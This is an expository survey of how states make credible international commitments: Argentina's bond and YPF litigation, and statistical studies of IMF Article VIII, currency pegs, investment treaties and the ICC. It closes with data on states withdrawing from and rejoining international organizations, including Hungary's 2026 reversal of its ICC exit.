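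Only a periodic interest payment was due on the new bonds, but the whole principal of the old bonds fell due at once after the default. The plaintiffs' share came to about $1.33 billion. If Argentina paid the interest on the new bonds in full, it owed the plaintiffs the full $1.33 billion, and if it paid half the interest, it owed them $665 million.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the order in August 2013. Its opinion, *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina* (2013), explains that immunity from execution did not apply because the order seized nothing and Argentina could pay with whatever money it liked. The judges thought an ordinary money judgment would be useless because Argentina had made clear that it would defy one. Argentina's lawyer had even told them that it would not voluntarily obey the injunction.

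Argentina's compliance mattered less than usual because the order also bound those who helped it pay. Argentina sent the interest to the Bank of New York Mellon, which passed it to the registered owners of the bonds and through clearing systems to investors. The order covered everyone in this chain except intermediary banks and the institutions that received the money at the end. A New York bank that defied a New York judge would risk punishment for contempt and had no reason to take that risk for Argentina.

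In June 2014 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal. Argentina sent the bank about $539 million for the new bondholders anyway, and the bank kept the money. The grace period ran out on 30 July, and Argentina defaulted on debt it was willing and able to pay. In September its Congress passed a law to move payments to Buenos Aires, out of reach of Griesa, the New York judge. He held Argentina in contempt, which had little practical effect. But few investors wanted to move to a payment system that might put them in breach of his order.

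Argentina still had reasons not to pay. If it paid these plaintiffs, other holdouts would demand the same, and the government put the total at about $15 billion, or more than half of its reserves. A clause in the new bonds also entitled their owners to any better terms that Argentina voluntarily offered the holdouts before the end of 2014. Kirchner's government still did not settle after the clause expired. It had called the funds vultures for years and promised never to pay them.

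Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and wanted Argentina to borrow abroad again. On 29 February 2016 his government agreed to pay NML and three other large funds about $4.65 billion, roughly 75 percent of their claims. Congress repealed the Lock Law a month later. In April Argentina sold $16.5 billion of new bonds and used about $9 billion of the proceeds to pay holdouts, after which Griesa's injunction ended.

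The injunction succeeded where seizures had failed because NML no longer had to find Argentine property, only to interrupt a payment that Argentina was determined to make through firms that had to obey American judges. The order would not have worked against a government that had stopped paying everyone. It also depended on bond wording that borrowers could change, and since 2014 many new bonds have stated that equal ranking does not require proportionate payment.

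### A $16.1 billion judgment that disappeared

Unlike the holders of the 1994 bonds, the shareholders of the oil company YPF had no promise under New York law, so they lost the largest judgment that an American court had ever awarded against a foreign state.

When Argentina privatized YPF in 1993, it amended the company's bylaws to protect small shareholders. If the government ever retook control, it would have to offer to buy everyone's shares at a price set by a formula. The prospectus for American investors included the same promise. In April 2012, President Cristina Kirchner announced that the state would take 51 percent of YPF from the Spanish company Repsol. Her deputy economy minister, Axel Kicillof, told the Senate that it would be "stupid" to follow the bylaws. Repsol settled in 2014 for $5 billion, but the smaller shareholders received no offer.

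One shareholder in the Argentine oil company YPF, the Petersen group, had owned about a quarter of the shares and went bankrupt. Burford Capital, a company that finances lawsuits, bought its claim for €15 million and sued in New York. In September 2023 Judge Loretta Preska awarded the shareholders $16.1 billion, about 45 percent of Argentina's national budget for 2024, but Argentina refused to pay.

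Burford had the usual problem of finding assets to seize. Argentina's reserves, embassies and military property were immune (Wolters Kluwer, *Is the YPF Case a Wake-up Call for Funders and Investors?*), so the plaintiffs asked for the YPF shares themselves. In 2025 Preska ordered Argentina to transfer them to New York. Only Argentina could carry out the order, and its law barred it from giving up the shares without a two-thirds vote in Congress. The US government backed Argentina's appeal, and the order never took effect. On 18 March 2026 the appeals court also suspended the plaintiffs' search for information (Galvez 2026, *What 2nd Circ. Discovery Stay Means For Sovereign Litigation*).

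Nine days later the same court overturned the judgment by two votes to one. The Second Circuit's *Petersen Energía Inversora et al. v. Argentine Republic* (2026) accepts that Argentina never made the offer the bylaws required. But the majority found that Argentine law, which governed the bylaws, gave the shareholders no damages, because it did not treat the bylaws as a contract in which shareholders owe each other obligations and because its expropriation rules barred such claims anyway.

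Steptoe's *Petersen v Argentina Second Circuit Reversal Highlights Challenges in Sovereign Suits* contrasts the reversal with a 2018 opinion by the same judge, Denny Chin, which suggested that the shareholders were right. The law firm observes that the documents had not changed since then, and that the main new development was the size of the award. This doesn't show that the amount swayed him, because the 2018 decision was only about whether American courts could hear the case. But the contrast illustrates how uncertain a promise is when its meaning depends on how a foreign court reads the promisor's own law.

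In a clearer example of the same weakness, described by Weidemaier and Gulati, Greece imposed losses in March 2012 on holders of bonds under Greek law but could not do the same to most of its foreign-law debt. Investors may not always notice the difference in time. In its latest filing, Argentina says that only 7 of 2,069 analysts' reports on YPF between 1993 and 2012 mentioned the promised offer (El Cronista's *Caso YPF*). Argentina is the defendant, so its count needs some caution, and analysts may take standard protections for granted, but the count suggests that the promise did little to raise the share price.

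The Second Circuit refused to rehear the case in June 2026. The plaintiffs petitioned the Supreme Court on 30 September, and Argentina filed its opposition on 2 December. The Court accepts few cases and rarely takes one that depends on foreign law. Burford has also opened an ICSID arbitration for $14.4 billion under Argentina's treaty with Spain, where the Petersen companies were registered. Such cases usually take five to ten years, according to Perfil's *Argentina le pidió a la Corte de EE.UU. que no revise el fallo...* (2026). Arbitrators would apply the treaty, so Argentina could not rely on its own law as a complete defence. If Burford won, it would still face the rules on immunity from execution.

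### Agreements that last while both sides gain

Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if it lasts only as long as each side expects to do better by keeping it than by ending it. No outsider has to decide who broke it, because the only penalty is losing its future benefits. Suppose a government could save 10 by defaulting but would then pay 1 more each year for its borrowing from then on. If its ministers discount the future at 5 percent a year, the extra borrowing costs are worth 20 today, so they pay the debt. If they discount it at 15 percent, those costs are worth only 6.7, so they default. A court order that cost the government another 1 a year would raise the total to 13.3, and the ministers would pay. In this view, an outside enforcer can increase the penalty for breaking a promise, but the government still decides whether to keep it.

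Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that England could borrow more after 1688 because it had become harder for the Crown to break its promises to lenders. Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend and had suspended repayment when it suited them. After the Revolution, the Crown needed Parliament's consent for taxes, and many members of Parliament would lose if the government defaulted. Kings who kept the bargain could expect money for their wars, while those who broke it risked being deposed, as James II had been. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in the 1730s. Later historians, including Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, found that British borrowing remained expensive for decades after 1688, so the new institutions cannot have reassured lenders at once.

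Foreign lenders have no seat in the borrower's parliament, but Weidemaier and Gulati list the reasons economists give for why governments repay even without a strong court. A government may want to borrow again, fear retaliation against its trade, or expect a default to damage its own banks and its hold on office. They distinguish a reputation for breaking promises from a reputation for economic instability. A country that has devalued its currency can reassure lenders by borrowing in dollars, but one that refuses to pay cannot reassure them as easily.

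The bond case supports much of this theory. A court order stopped Argentina from paying its other creditors for almost two years without making it pay the holdouts. Argentina paid them after electing a president who valued foreign loans more. Kirchner's government had already settled several ICSID awards, compensated Repsol and agreed to repay foreign governments without an injunction in 2013 and 2014, when it hoped to return to the markets.

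But Argentina's desire to borrow doesn't fully explain the settlement. Between 2005 and 2014 it paid the new bondholders and gave the holdouts nothing, and it could have continued to do so if Griesa had not linked the two debts. Macri's government could not have sold its bonds in New York in April 2016 while the injunction was in force. The funds got 75 percent, while those who had accepted the exchanges got about a third or less, and the difference is a rough measure of what the court added.

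Lenders did not punish Argentina for long. In June 2017, little more than a year after the settlement, it sold $2.75 billion of 100-year bonds. It defaulted again in May 2020.

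## Statistical evidence on whether outside commitments buy credibility

The investors who bought Argentina's 100-year bonds in 2017 misjudged the country, but one case cannot show whether outside commitments usually earn trust. Comparing many countries helps only if researchers can account for selection, because governments that commit themselves may already differ from those that do not.

Suppose 50 of 100 countries have disciplined governments, which restrict foreign payments in 10 percent of years, and the other 50 have undisciplined governments, which restrict them in 60 percent. Any of these countries may join a treaty against such restrictions, but joining doesn't change how any government behaves.

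| Who joins | Members restrict payments in | Non-members restrict payments in | Apparent effect of the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 disciplined countries | 10% of years | 60% of years | 50 points |
| 40 disciplined and 10 undisciplined | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| 25 of each | 35% | 35% | None |

Anyone who knew which governments were disciplined could compare governments of the same type and would find no effect in any row. But researchers usually have only partial signs of discipline, such as income or foreign reserves. Following one country over time doesn't solve the problem either, because a country may join just after a disciplined government takes office. Its conduct would then improve around the time of joining even if joining had no effect.

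Selection can also make a useful commitment look harmful. Von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) gives the example of a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy don't, those who took it will look worse. Vreeland faced this difficulty with IMF programmes.

### A promise about foreign payments

The longest argument over selection concerns Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty. A country that accepts it promises not to restrict current payments abroad, so an importer who owes a foreign supplier dollars must be able to buy them. Members can delay accepting indefinitely, but can't formally withdraw their acceptance afterwards. The IMF rarely punishes a breach.

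Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that governments accept Article VIII because traders and investors doubt that their economies will stay open, and that breaking a legal promise damages a government's reputation more than reversing an ordinary policy. The data were 3,100 yearly observations of 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 percent of their yearly observations, and other countries did so in 76 percent of theirs. Simmons then controlled for growth, reserves, the balance of payments, swings in export and import prices, borrowing from the IMF and the time since a country last had restrictions. Among countries alike in these respects, the chance of restrictions was 87 percent without the commitment and 69 percent with it.

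The effect peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country lifted its restrictions and disappeared by the sixth year. Simmons thought the early years mattered most because the economy was still unstable and the officials who ran the controls were still in place. The IMF itself seemed to do little enforcing, since countries using its loans were more likely to restrict payments. Countries that had accepted the article complied more often when others in their region did, which Simmons took as a sign that they were competing for the same investors' trust.

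Von Stein used the same data to examine what countries did before they signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent about four years before signing. The IMF usually urged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions, so removing them was in effect a condition of signing.

To allow for traits that nobody can measure, such as a government's commitment to open markets, von Stein estimated three linked equations: one for the decision to sign, one for restrictions among signatories and one for restrictions among other countries. Among signatories, there was a clear tendency for countries that signed sooner than their economies would predict to also restrict payments less than their economies would predict. The model includes a hidden trait to account for this pattern and removes its influence from the treaty's estimated effect. After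 this correction, signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mostly screens countries. Governments that don't intend to stay open are unwilling to do the work needed to qualify, so investors can learn something from a signature even if it constrains nobody. In Fearon's terms, that work is a sunk cost, whereas Simmons had described Article VIII as tying governments' hands.

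Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen for countries likely to comply and constrain them. A government that is about to stake its reputation on a promise has reason to start keeping it early, so the treaty may have caused some of the improvement before signing. Von Stein had anticipated this argument and pointed out that a government worried about its reputation would not comply less after signing, yet the share of countries with payment restrictions rose somewhat from about two years afterwards.

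Simmons and Hopkins also found that von Stein's equation for the decision to sign included a marker for the years after signing. That marker predicts signing perfectly, so the standard method has no valid solution, even if the software prints one. They then separated the changes von Stein had made to the original model. The table gives the estimated effect of signing for a country one year past its last restriction.

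| Model | Reduction in the chance of restrictions (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons's original method | 26 | 20 to 32 |
| The same, with von Stein's formula for turning conditions into probabilities | 22 | 17 to 27 |
| Simmons's model with von Stein's treatment of time | 12 | 8 to 17 |
| Von Stein's model, allowing for hidden traits | 13 | −4 to 29 |

Most of the fall comes from how the models handle time. A country that restricted payments last year is likely to do so this year, and the model must separate that inertia from the treaty's effect. Simmons fitted a smooth curve to the years since the last restriction, while von Stein mainly used separate markers for the most recent ones. When Simmons and Hopkins held everything else in von Stein's model fixed, allowing for hidden traits lowered the estimate by only about 4 points. This weakens von Stein's claim about selection,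 but it also shows that Simmons's original figure depended on a technical choice that neither side could call wrong.

Simmons and Hopkins then tried matching, which pairs each country that signed with a similar one that did not. They added indirect measures of political will, such as openness to foreign capital and membership in the world trade system. Good matches were scarce, because the average signatory had a 43 percent estimated chance of signing in the period studied, compared with 2 percent for the average candidate match. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments, but the interval was wide, from 4 to 43 points.

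This is better evidence than a comparison of all members with all non-members, but it has a weakness that the discussion of hidden traits does not cover. In the first matched sample, two-thirds of the signatories still had restrictions in the year before they signed. Since the IMF generally did not let a country sign with restrictions in force, these countries may have lifted them to sign. The estimate cannot separate the effect of that entry requirement from the effect of the promise, and because it stops one year after signing, it does not show whether the improvement lasted.

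The promise may not fully bind later governments either, even if ministers made it for that purpose. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, found that a shift in a government's partisan orientation, to the left or the right, affects its compliance with legal commitments to integrate capital markets.

All these studies measure what governments did, not what others expected of them, and a government may keep its word for years without being trusted. Monetary data come closer to measuring trust, because savers who expect inflation hold less of the currency.

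### Whether pegs and currency boards lower inflation

Atish Ghosh, Anne-Marie Gulde and Holger Wolf compared currency boards with ordinary pegs and floating currencies in *Currency Boards: More than a Quick Fix?* (2000). Countries with boards had lower inflation than either group. An earlier version estimated that inflation was about 4 percentage points a year lower under boards than under ordinary pegs.

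They traced this advantage to a discipline effect, in which boards printed less money, and a confidence effect, in which people were willing to hold more of it. If the money supply grows by 10 percent in a year and people want to hold 4 percent more money, prices rise by about 6 percent. If they want to hold 8 percent more, prices rise by only about 2 percent. The confidence effect is therefore fairly direct evidence of credibility, although people also hold more money when inflation is falling for other reasons.

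Few countries had a modern currency board, and several had adopted one after very high inflation, which seldom lasts long under any regime. Growth was also higher under boards, but the three economists warned that this might be a rebound from a slump. They called the boards' historical record excellent, with almost no forced exits. Argentina abandoned its board just over a year later, so their figures include the low inflation of the 1990s but not the losses of 2002.

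In *Checks and Balances, Private Information, and the Credibility of Monetary Commitments* (2002), Philip Keefer and David Stasavage reasoned that a government with unchecked power can overrule an independent central bank, and found that independence lowered inflation only where other political actors could block such a move. This comparison guards against one form of selection. If countries had independent central banks merely because they disliked inflation, independence should go with low inflation whether or not the government faced checks.

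Pegs did not depend on domestic checks in the same way. Keefer and Stasavage found that pegs helped most where the public had trouble telling whether inflation came from bad luck or from the government. This fits the argument that a peg is useful because anyone can look up the exchange rate. It also suggests that importing credibility is most valuable to governments without strong domestic institutions, which may be the least able to keep a peg.

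Arvai and Duque Gabriel (2024), in *Gains from Commitment*, tested that idea on the widest sample, 170 economies from 1950 to 2019. They counted 282 moves to a more fixed exchange rate, including entry into the euro. Inflation averaged 11.9 percent under floating rates and 4.8 percent under pegs, but countries don't peg at random. High inflation, slow growth and low credibility in earlier years made a move to a peg more likely.

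To correct for this, they give more weight to surprising pegs. They first estimate each country's chance of pegging in a given year from its past inflation, growth, trade and government spending. A peg with a 50 percent chance counts twice, and one with a 10 percent chance counts ten times, the maximum weight. Spain's peg to the German mark in 1994, which they attribute mainly to its wish to join the euro, gets more weight than Ukraine's peg to the dollar in 2000, which followed an economic crisis.

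After five years, prices were on average 13.4 percent lower than they would have been without the peg, or about 2.2 percentage points less inflation a year. A note to one of the charts puts the price difference at 17.5 percent instead. Output was 4 percent higher, and short-term interest rates fell by more than 2.5 percentage points. The fall in interest rates is the best sign of credibility here because it was about as large as the fall in inflation, as one would expect if lenders believed that lower inflation would last.

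To see which countries gain most, they give each country a credibility score from 0 to 100. They choose the score that makes inflation in a model in Barro and Gordon's tradition match actual inflation. Italy scores 19 for 1972 to 1985, 85 for 1986 to 1999 and 99 for the euro years. The table shows what their estimates imply for three scores.

| Credibility score | Estimated price level five years after pegging, compared with not pegging |
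|---|---|
| 40 | 37 percent lower |
| 60 | 20 percent lower |
| 80 | Slightly higher |

The result supports Giavazzi and Pagano's conclusion that importing discipline mainly helps countries with a serious inflation problem. It may also explain why Arvai and Duque Gabriel's findings differ from those of Oleg Itskhoki and Dmitry Mukhin, who found that changes of exchange-rate regime left output and consumption largely unaffected. Arvai and Duque Gabriel argue that the countries in that study were mostly credible already or, when combined, credible enough to have little to gain.

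But the scores are calculated from inflation, so "less credible countries gain most" means almost the same as "inflation falls furthest where it has been highest." That would often happen without a peg, and controlling for the previous two years' inflation may not remove the problem. The scores do rise with the average tenure of central bank governors and with a separate index of how steady inflation expectations are, but they are only weakly related to one index of legal central-bank independence. The gain in output did not clearly depend on the score.

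Arvai and Duque Gabriel's estimates almost entirely omit the losses when a peg collapses. The main estimate leaves out countries that moved towards a floating currency within an eight-year window. A second method, which compares countries that pegged with countries whose regime did not change, drops pegs that lasted less than five years. The study also excludes countries whose inflation was above 100 percent in the year before their currency regime changed, which removes Argentina's convertibility law of 1991. The figures therefore describe pegs that survived. In the study's model, if leaving a peg costs 5 percent of GDP, Italy's peg lasts about five years on average.

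A study that leaves out short-lived pegs cannot show what a government should expect when it adopts one, because collapses could cancel the average gain. As a rough calculation, if a surviving peg leaves output higher by the estimated 4 percent and a collapse leaves it 20 percent lower, roughly Argentina's fall between 1998 and 2002, the average gain disappears once one peg in six collapses. Most exits from pegs do far less damage than Argentina's, so the true break-even rate is probably higher.

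### Whether investment treaties attract investors

The number of investment treaties and the amount of foreign investment both grew quickly in the 1990s, when many countries were also selling state companies and opening their markets, so both could have grown without either causing the other. Investment may also lead to treaties, because a rich country may seek one with a country where its companies are already investing.

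Early studies disagreed about whether investment treaties attract foreign investment. Mary Hallward-Driemeier's *Do Bilateral Investment Treaties Attract Foreign Direct Investment?* (2003) followed investment from rich countries to developing ones over two decades and found little sign that treaties increased it. Eric Neumayer and Laura Spess's *Do Bilateral Investment Treaties Increase Foreign Direct Investment to Developing Countries?* (2005) found that countries with more treaties received substantially more investment. The results differ partly because the first study looked at flows between pairs of countries and the second at each country's total.

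Emma Aisbett (2009) examined the selection problem in *Bilateral Investment Treaties and Foreign Direct Investment*. She found a strong correlation between treaties and investment, but it did not hold once she accounted for why countries had signed. She also found no evidence that a treaty signals a safe climate to investors in general. Andrew Kerner (2009), in *Why Should I Believe You?*, did find such a signal, because treaties seemed to attract investors both from the partner country and from countries the treaties did not protect. If he is right, part of a treaty's value comes from what a government gives up by signing it.

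Josef Brada, Zdenek Drabek and Ichiro Iwasaki combined 2,107 estimates from 74 studies in their meta-analysis, *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?* (2021), and judged the effect of investment agreements to be negligible. Pooling can't repair a flaw that most of the studies share. But the most likely flaw, that treaties follow investment, would make treaties look more effective than they are, so a result near zero is more convincing.

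Poulsen's interviews support the same conclusion. If many governments signed treaties without reading them, their intentions affected signing less than in the case of Article VIII, so selection should distort these comparisons less. Careless signing is also a reason to expect no effect, since a host government will hardly change its behaviour because of a treaty it has forgotten, and some investors may not know about the treaty either.

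The average may also hide gains and losses that cancel out. In *Contingent Credibility* (2011), Todd Allee and Clint Peinhardt found that treaties brought in more investment only if the government had not been sued at ICSID. Investment fell in states that faced a case, and fell further in those that lost one. If a treaty raised investment by 10 percent in two-thirds of countries and a claim cut it by 20 percent in the other third, the average effect would be zero.

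Allee and Peinhardt's finding that foreign investment falls after investors bring claims against a government is the best evidence that investors watch whether a government keeps a promise, not just whether it has made one. The treaty then works less as a source of credibility than as a public test that a government can fail. But claims aren't random. Argentina's cases followed a crisis that would have driven investors away even without the lawsuits. Allee and Peinhardt controlled for economic conditions, but no set of controls can fully separate the effect of a lawsuit from that of the crisis that caused it.

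### Promises about human rights and war crimes

Selection takes another form at the International Criminal Court, which can prosecute a member state's own leaders for atrocities. In *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (2010), Beth Simmons and Allison Danner argued that joining makes a government's promises of restraint toward rebels more believable when its own courts and voters could not hold it to them. Peaceful democracies can join because they have little to fear. In their data, both groups joined more readily than countries with a recent civil war and stronger domestic institutions.

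Simmons and Danner also found that governments with weak domestic accountability took tentative steps towards peace after joining. If they are right about who joins, this is encouraging, since one would expect violence to continue in these countries. However, a government may also join because the war is already winding down.

Terrence Chapman and Stephen Chaudoin (2013), in *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court*, found nearly the opposite pattern, with undemocratic states that had weak legal systems and a history of domestic violence tending not to join. If that is right, members look peaceful partly because the most dangerous governments stayed out, as in the first row of the invented example. Both studies cover a short period and few countries that combine recent war with weak institutions, so how each classifies governments can easily change its result.

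Lupu's *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013) offers a way to measure the hidden traits over which von Stein disagreed with Simmons and Hopkins. Lupu places states on a scale by the treaties they have joined, much as political scientists often place legislators by their votes, and then matches states that were about equally likely to join a particular human-rights treaty. Lupu finds that the convention on discrimination against women improved women's rights, but that the convention against torture and the covenant on civil and political rights had no notable effect. One possible reason is that a discriminatory law is public, so women can challenge it in court, while torturers hide the evidence that a judge would need.

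## Statistical evidence on which states leave and whether they return

A government can hide torture from a court, but it must give written notice to leave a treaty. Departures are therefore much easier to count than breaches, and researchers now have records covering more than a century.

### How treaties provide for leaving

Withdrawal clauses vary widely, according to Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005), although legal scholars long treated them as boilerplate. Some treaties let a state leave at any time, and others only after a fixed number of years, at set intervals or on a single occasion. Arms control treaties often require the state to explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, although the state itself judges whether they have. The most common clause requires six or twelve months' notice but no reasons. Koremenos and Nau found withdrawal clauses in 60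 percent of a random sample of 142 agreements, which Helfer cites in *Terminating Treaties*. Almost all the human-rights treaties had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did.

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that members cannot leave unless they meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Some governments have left organizations anyway, including the Soviet Union and its allies, which left the World Health Organization around 1950, and Indonesia, which left the United Nations in 1965. They returned within a few years, accepted the fiction that they had only stopped taking part, and often paid some of the dues they had missed. Helfer suspects that a ban on leaving may not be the best way to keep states cooperating.

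Helfer regards a withdrawal clause as insurance. Suppose a treaty runs for ten years, and a government sees an 80 percent chance of gaining 1 a year from it and a 20 percent chance of losing 5 a year. If it can't leave, its expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so it won't sign. If it can recognize a bad outcome in the first year and leave by the end of the second, its expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. But a partner that needs three years to recover an investment can count on only one year's notice, so it may not invest.

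Leaving also differs legally from breaking the treaty. The remaining members can't retaliate as they could against a breach, and the treaty's tribunal can't judge what the state does after it leaves. But the state's duties continue through the notice period, and it remains responsible for earlier violations. Under the Vienna Convention, it can cancel its notice before the notice takes effect.

### Counting departures

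The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas compiled the largest record of departures from international organizations. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), they explain that organizations do not report membership changes to any common register, so the two researchers searched news reports and supplemented them with archives and other sources. They included only organizations founded by treaty, with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings.

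Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found 488 exits between 1914 and 2022, across 198 countries and 534 organizations. In about a fifth of these, the organization suspended the state. The other 387 were withdrawals, or three to four a year worldwide. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), they report that at least one member announced its departure in 1.4 percent of organization-years. At that rate, an average organization would go about seventy years between such announcements.

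Withdrawals cluster in times of upheaval. The Axis powers and others left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization in the late 1930s, and the Soviet bloc left several global organizations between 1949 and 1952. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no upward trend in withdrawals, even though the number of organizations has grown. This finding is fairly convincing because newspapers probably missed some early departures from obscure organizations, which would make withdrawals appear to rise over time.

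Helfer's count is much larger because it covers multilateral treaties, most of which have no organization attached. He found 1,547 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, or about 26 a year. They came from only 191 of 5,416 treaties, an average of eight each.

Neither count includes most of the exits in the earlier case histories. Argentina's repeal of its convertibility law and Zimbabwe's return to its own money are missing because neither country left an organization or a multilateral treaty. Poland's refusal to accept EU court rulings and the United States' blocking of appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body are missing because both countries remained members. If governments that resent an enforcer usually disobey it quietly instead of leaving, a count of departures will understate how often enforcers are resented.

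### Which states leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states that leave an organization tend to be dissatisfied with it, to want policies far from those of the other members, and to be losing power relative to them. A state with outlying preferences has more to complain about and fewer allies to help it change the rules from inside. A declining state has a reason to press its demands soon, because it will have less influence later.

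They find no systematic link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism, though many commentators assume one. Populist leaders freely attack international organizations, but most populist and nationalist governments do not leave them. According to the 2024 paper, the evidence on nationalism covers 1975–2014, so it ends before the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first election. At least one other political scientist has since concluded that nationalism does drive withdrawals. The link could also have been weak on average over those forty years but strong since 2016.

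The second unexpected result is that states are no more likely to leave organizations that have more authority or tougher enforcement. Researchers disagree about this too. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found that organizations with more authority have more withdrawals, while Dijkstra and Ghassim found no relationship.

Even if the result holds, governments may still dislike being bound. States that dislike strong enforcement may never join a strong organization, as von Stein argued about Article VIII of the IMF's treaty. Strong organizations may also be hard to leave, as the EU would have been for Poland. Either effect could hide governments' dislike of authority, and comparing withdrawal rates can't separate the two effects.

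### Leaving as a way of bargaining

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas interpret most withdrawals as a last attempt to change an organization after votes, funding and diplomacy have failed. By some calculations, they say, governments carry out about 10 percent of their threats to leave. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. It won lower costs, especially in relation to China, and cancelled the notice before it took effect.

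An unfulfilled threat may have succeeded, as this one did, or been a bluff, and the 90 percent figure doesn't distinguish the two. Trump's 2018 threat to leave NATO is hard to classify because other members then moved faster towards spending 2 percent of GDP on defence, but they had already agreed to that goal in 2014.

The finding about declining states is the best evidence for the bargaining interpretation. A state that only wanted to leave an organization would have no special reason to do so while its influence was at its peak. But bargaining does not explain every departure. Canada left three organizations in the early 2010s to save money. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS after it suspended them over military coups. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe their departure as an effort to save face.

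### What leaving costs

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, find that leaving an international organization harms a state's reputation. They see organizations as a way for states to tie their own hands, so leaving one should make others doubt the state's remaining promises. After withdrawals, measures of political risk and investor confidence worsened. The states that left were also less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and other countries were less likely to sign treaties with them. Helfer expected little reputational harm to a state that leaves lawfully, after proper notice, unless it abandons something as prominent as a major organization.

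Selection also complicates these results. A coup or a turn against foreign cooperation could cause both the withdrawal and the lower rating. A treaty needs two willing parties, so a state that leaves may sign fewer new ones partly because it has lost interest in them.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that the material losses from leaving were small on average, though they tested this only for economic organizations. One reason they give is that states choose which organizations to leave, and a government will more readily quit one it can do without. The average loss among leavers is therefore a poor guide to what a member of the EU or a user of the euro would lose.

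An organization usually survives a member's withdrawal. In the 2024 analysis, withdrawals overall did not significantly raise the chance that an organization would cease to operate the following year. When a founding member left, the estimated risk was about five times higher, with a margin of error from roughly 1.4 to 20 times. Probably no organization in the sample died in the year after an economically powerful member left, which would explain the analysis's extreme estimate that such departures help organizations survive. With about 100 of these departures and a yearly death rate of 0.7 percent, we would expect fewer than one death even if the departures had no effect.

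### Who comes back

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimated in 2024 that 40 percent of withdrawing states rejoin the same organization, and in 2026 that about half do. Suspended states return more often, in 80 percent of cases, according to United Nations University's *Exit from International Organizations*. These figures may understate how many states will eventually return, since those that left recently have had little time to change their minds.

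| State and organization | Left | Returned | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, International Whaling Commission | 1959 | 1962 | The commission's whaling rules |
| United States, UNESCO | 1984 | 2003 | UNESCO's budget and hiring; Washington also wanted support for the Iraq war |
| Iceland, International Whaling Commission | 1992 | 2002 | Iceland's terms: it rejoined with a reservation against the ban on commercial whaling |
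| United States, UNESCO | 2018 | 2023 | The president, and UNESCO's management |
| Japan, International Whaling Commission | 2018 | Not returned | The ban remains |

Returns of this kind fit the bargaining interpretation when the organization has reformed. When voters have replaced the government, as with Honduras and ICSID, a return suggests that membership depends on who is in office, so partners must judge the opposition's intentions as well as the government's.

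Hungary is a recent example. When the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, visited Budapest in April 2025, he was under an International Criminal Court arrest warrant for alleged crimes in Gaza. Hungary, as a member, had a duty to arrest him, but Viktor Orbán's government refused. During the visit it announced that Hungary would leave the court, which it called "political", according to Krisztina Than's report for Reuters. It gave formal notice in June, so the departure would take effect on 2 June 2026.

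Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar by a landslide. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Road Back to the Rule of Law Runs through the ICC* (2026) records that Magyar promised to stop Hungary's withdrawal from the ICC, and to arrest Netanyahu if he came to Budapest that October. Parliament passed the necessary law on 27 May. On 29 May the government notified the UN secretary-general that it was cancelling its notice, and the court welcomed the decision on 1 June, according to The African Mirror's *Hungary reverses ICC exit, avoiding historic break with international court* (2026). The withdrawal would have taken effect on 2 June.

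The one-year notice period kept Hungary in the court only because of when it began. If Orbán had given notice in April 2025, when he announced his plan, Hungary would already have left when Magyar took office and would have had to apply to rejoin. The notice period did not make Orbán's government obey the court. Hungary broke its duty to arrest Netanyahu while it was a full member, and a count of withdrawals would include at most the notice that followed, not the breach.

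Hungary fits some of the general findings better than others. It was an outlier, since leaving would have made it the only EU country outside the court. But Orbán does not seem to have been bargaining for a reform of the court, and he was one of Europe's best-known populists.

### Brexit and the American list

Britain's departure from the European Union grew out of a bargaining threat. Prime Minister David Cameron promised a referendum on membership, won modest concessions from the other members in February 2016, and lost the vote that June. Most voters did not think the concessions were enough. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, after three extensions of the two-year limit. The EU court ruled in 2018 that Britain could cancel its notice without the other members' consent, but no British government did so.

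No other member followed Britain out of the EU. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that support for integration rose in other EU countries after the referendum and during the long negotiations, and note that a damaging departure can deter others. By contrast, after Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries followed by 2017. Leaving that organization disrupted little at home, which may be why so many were willing to do it.

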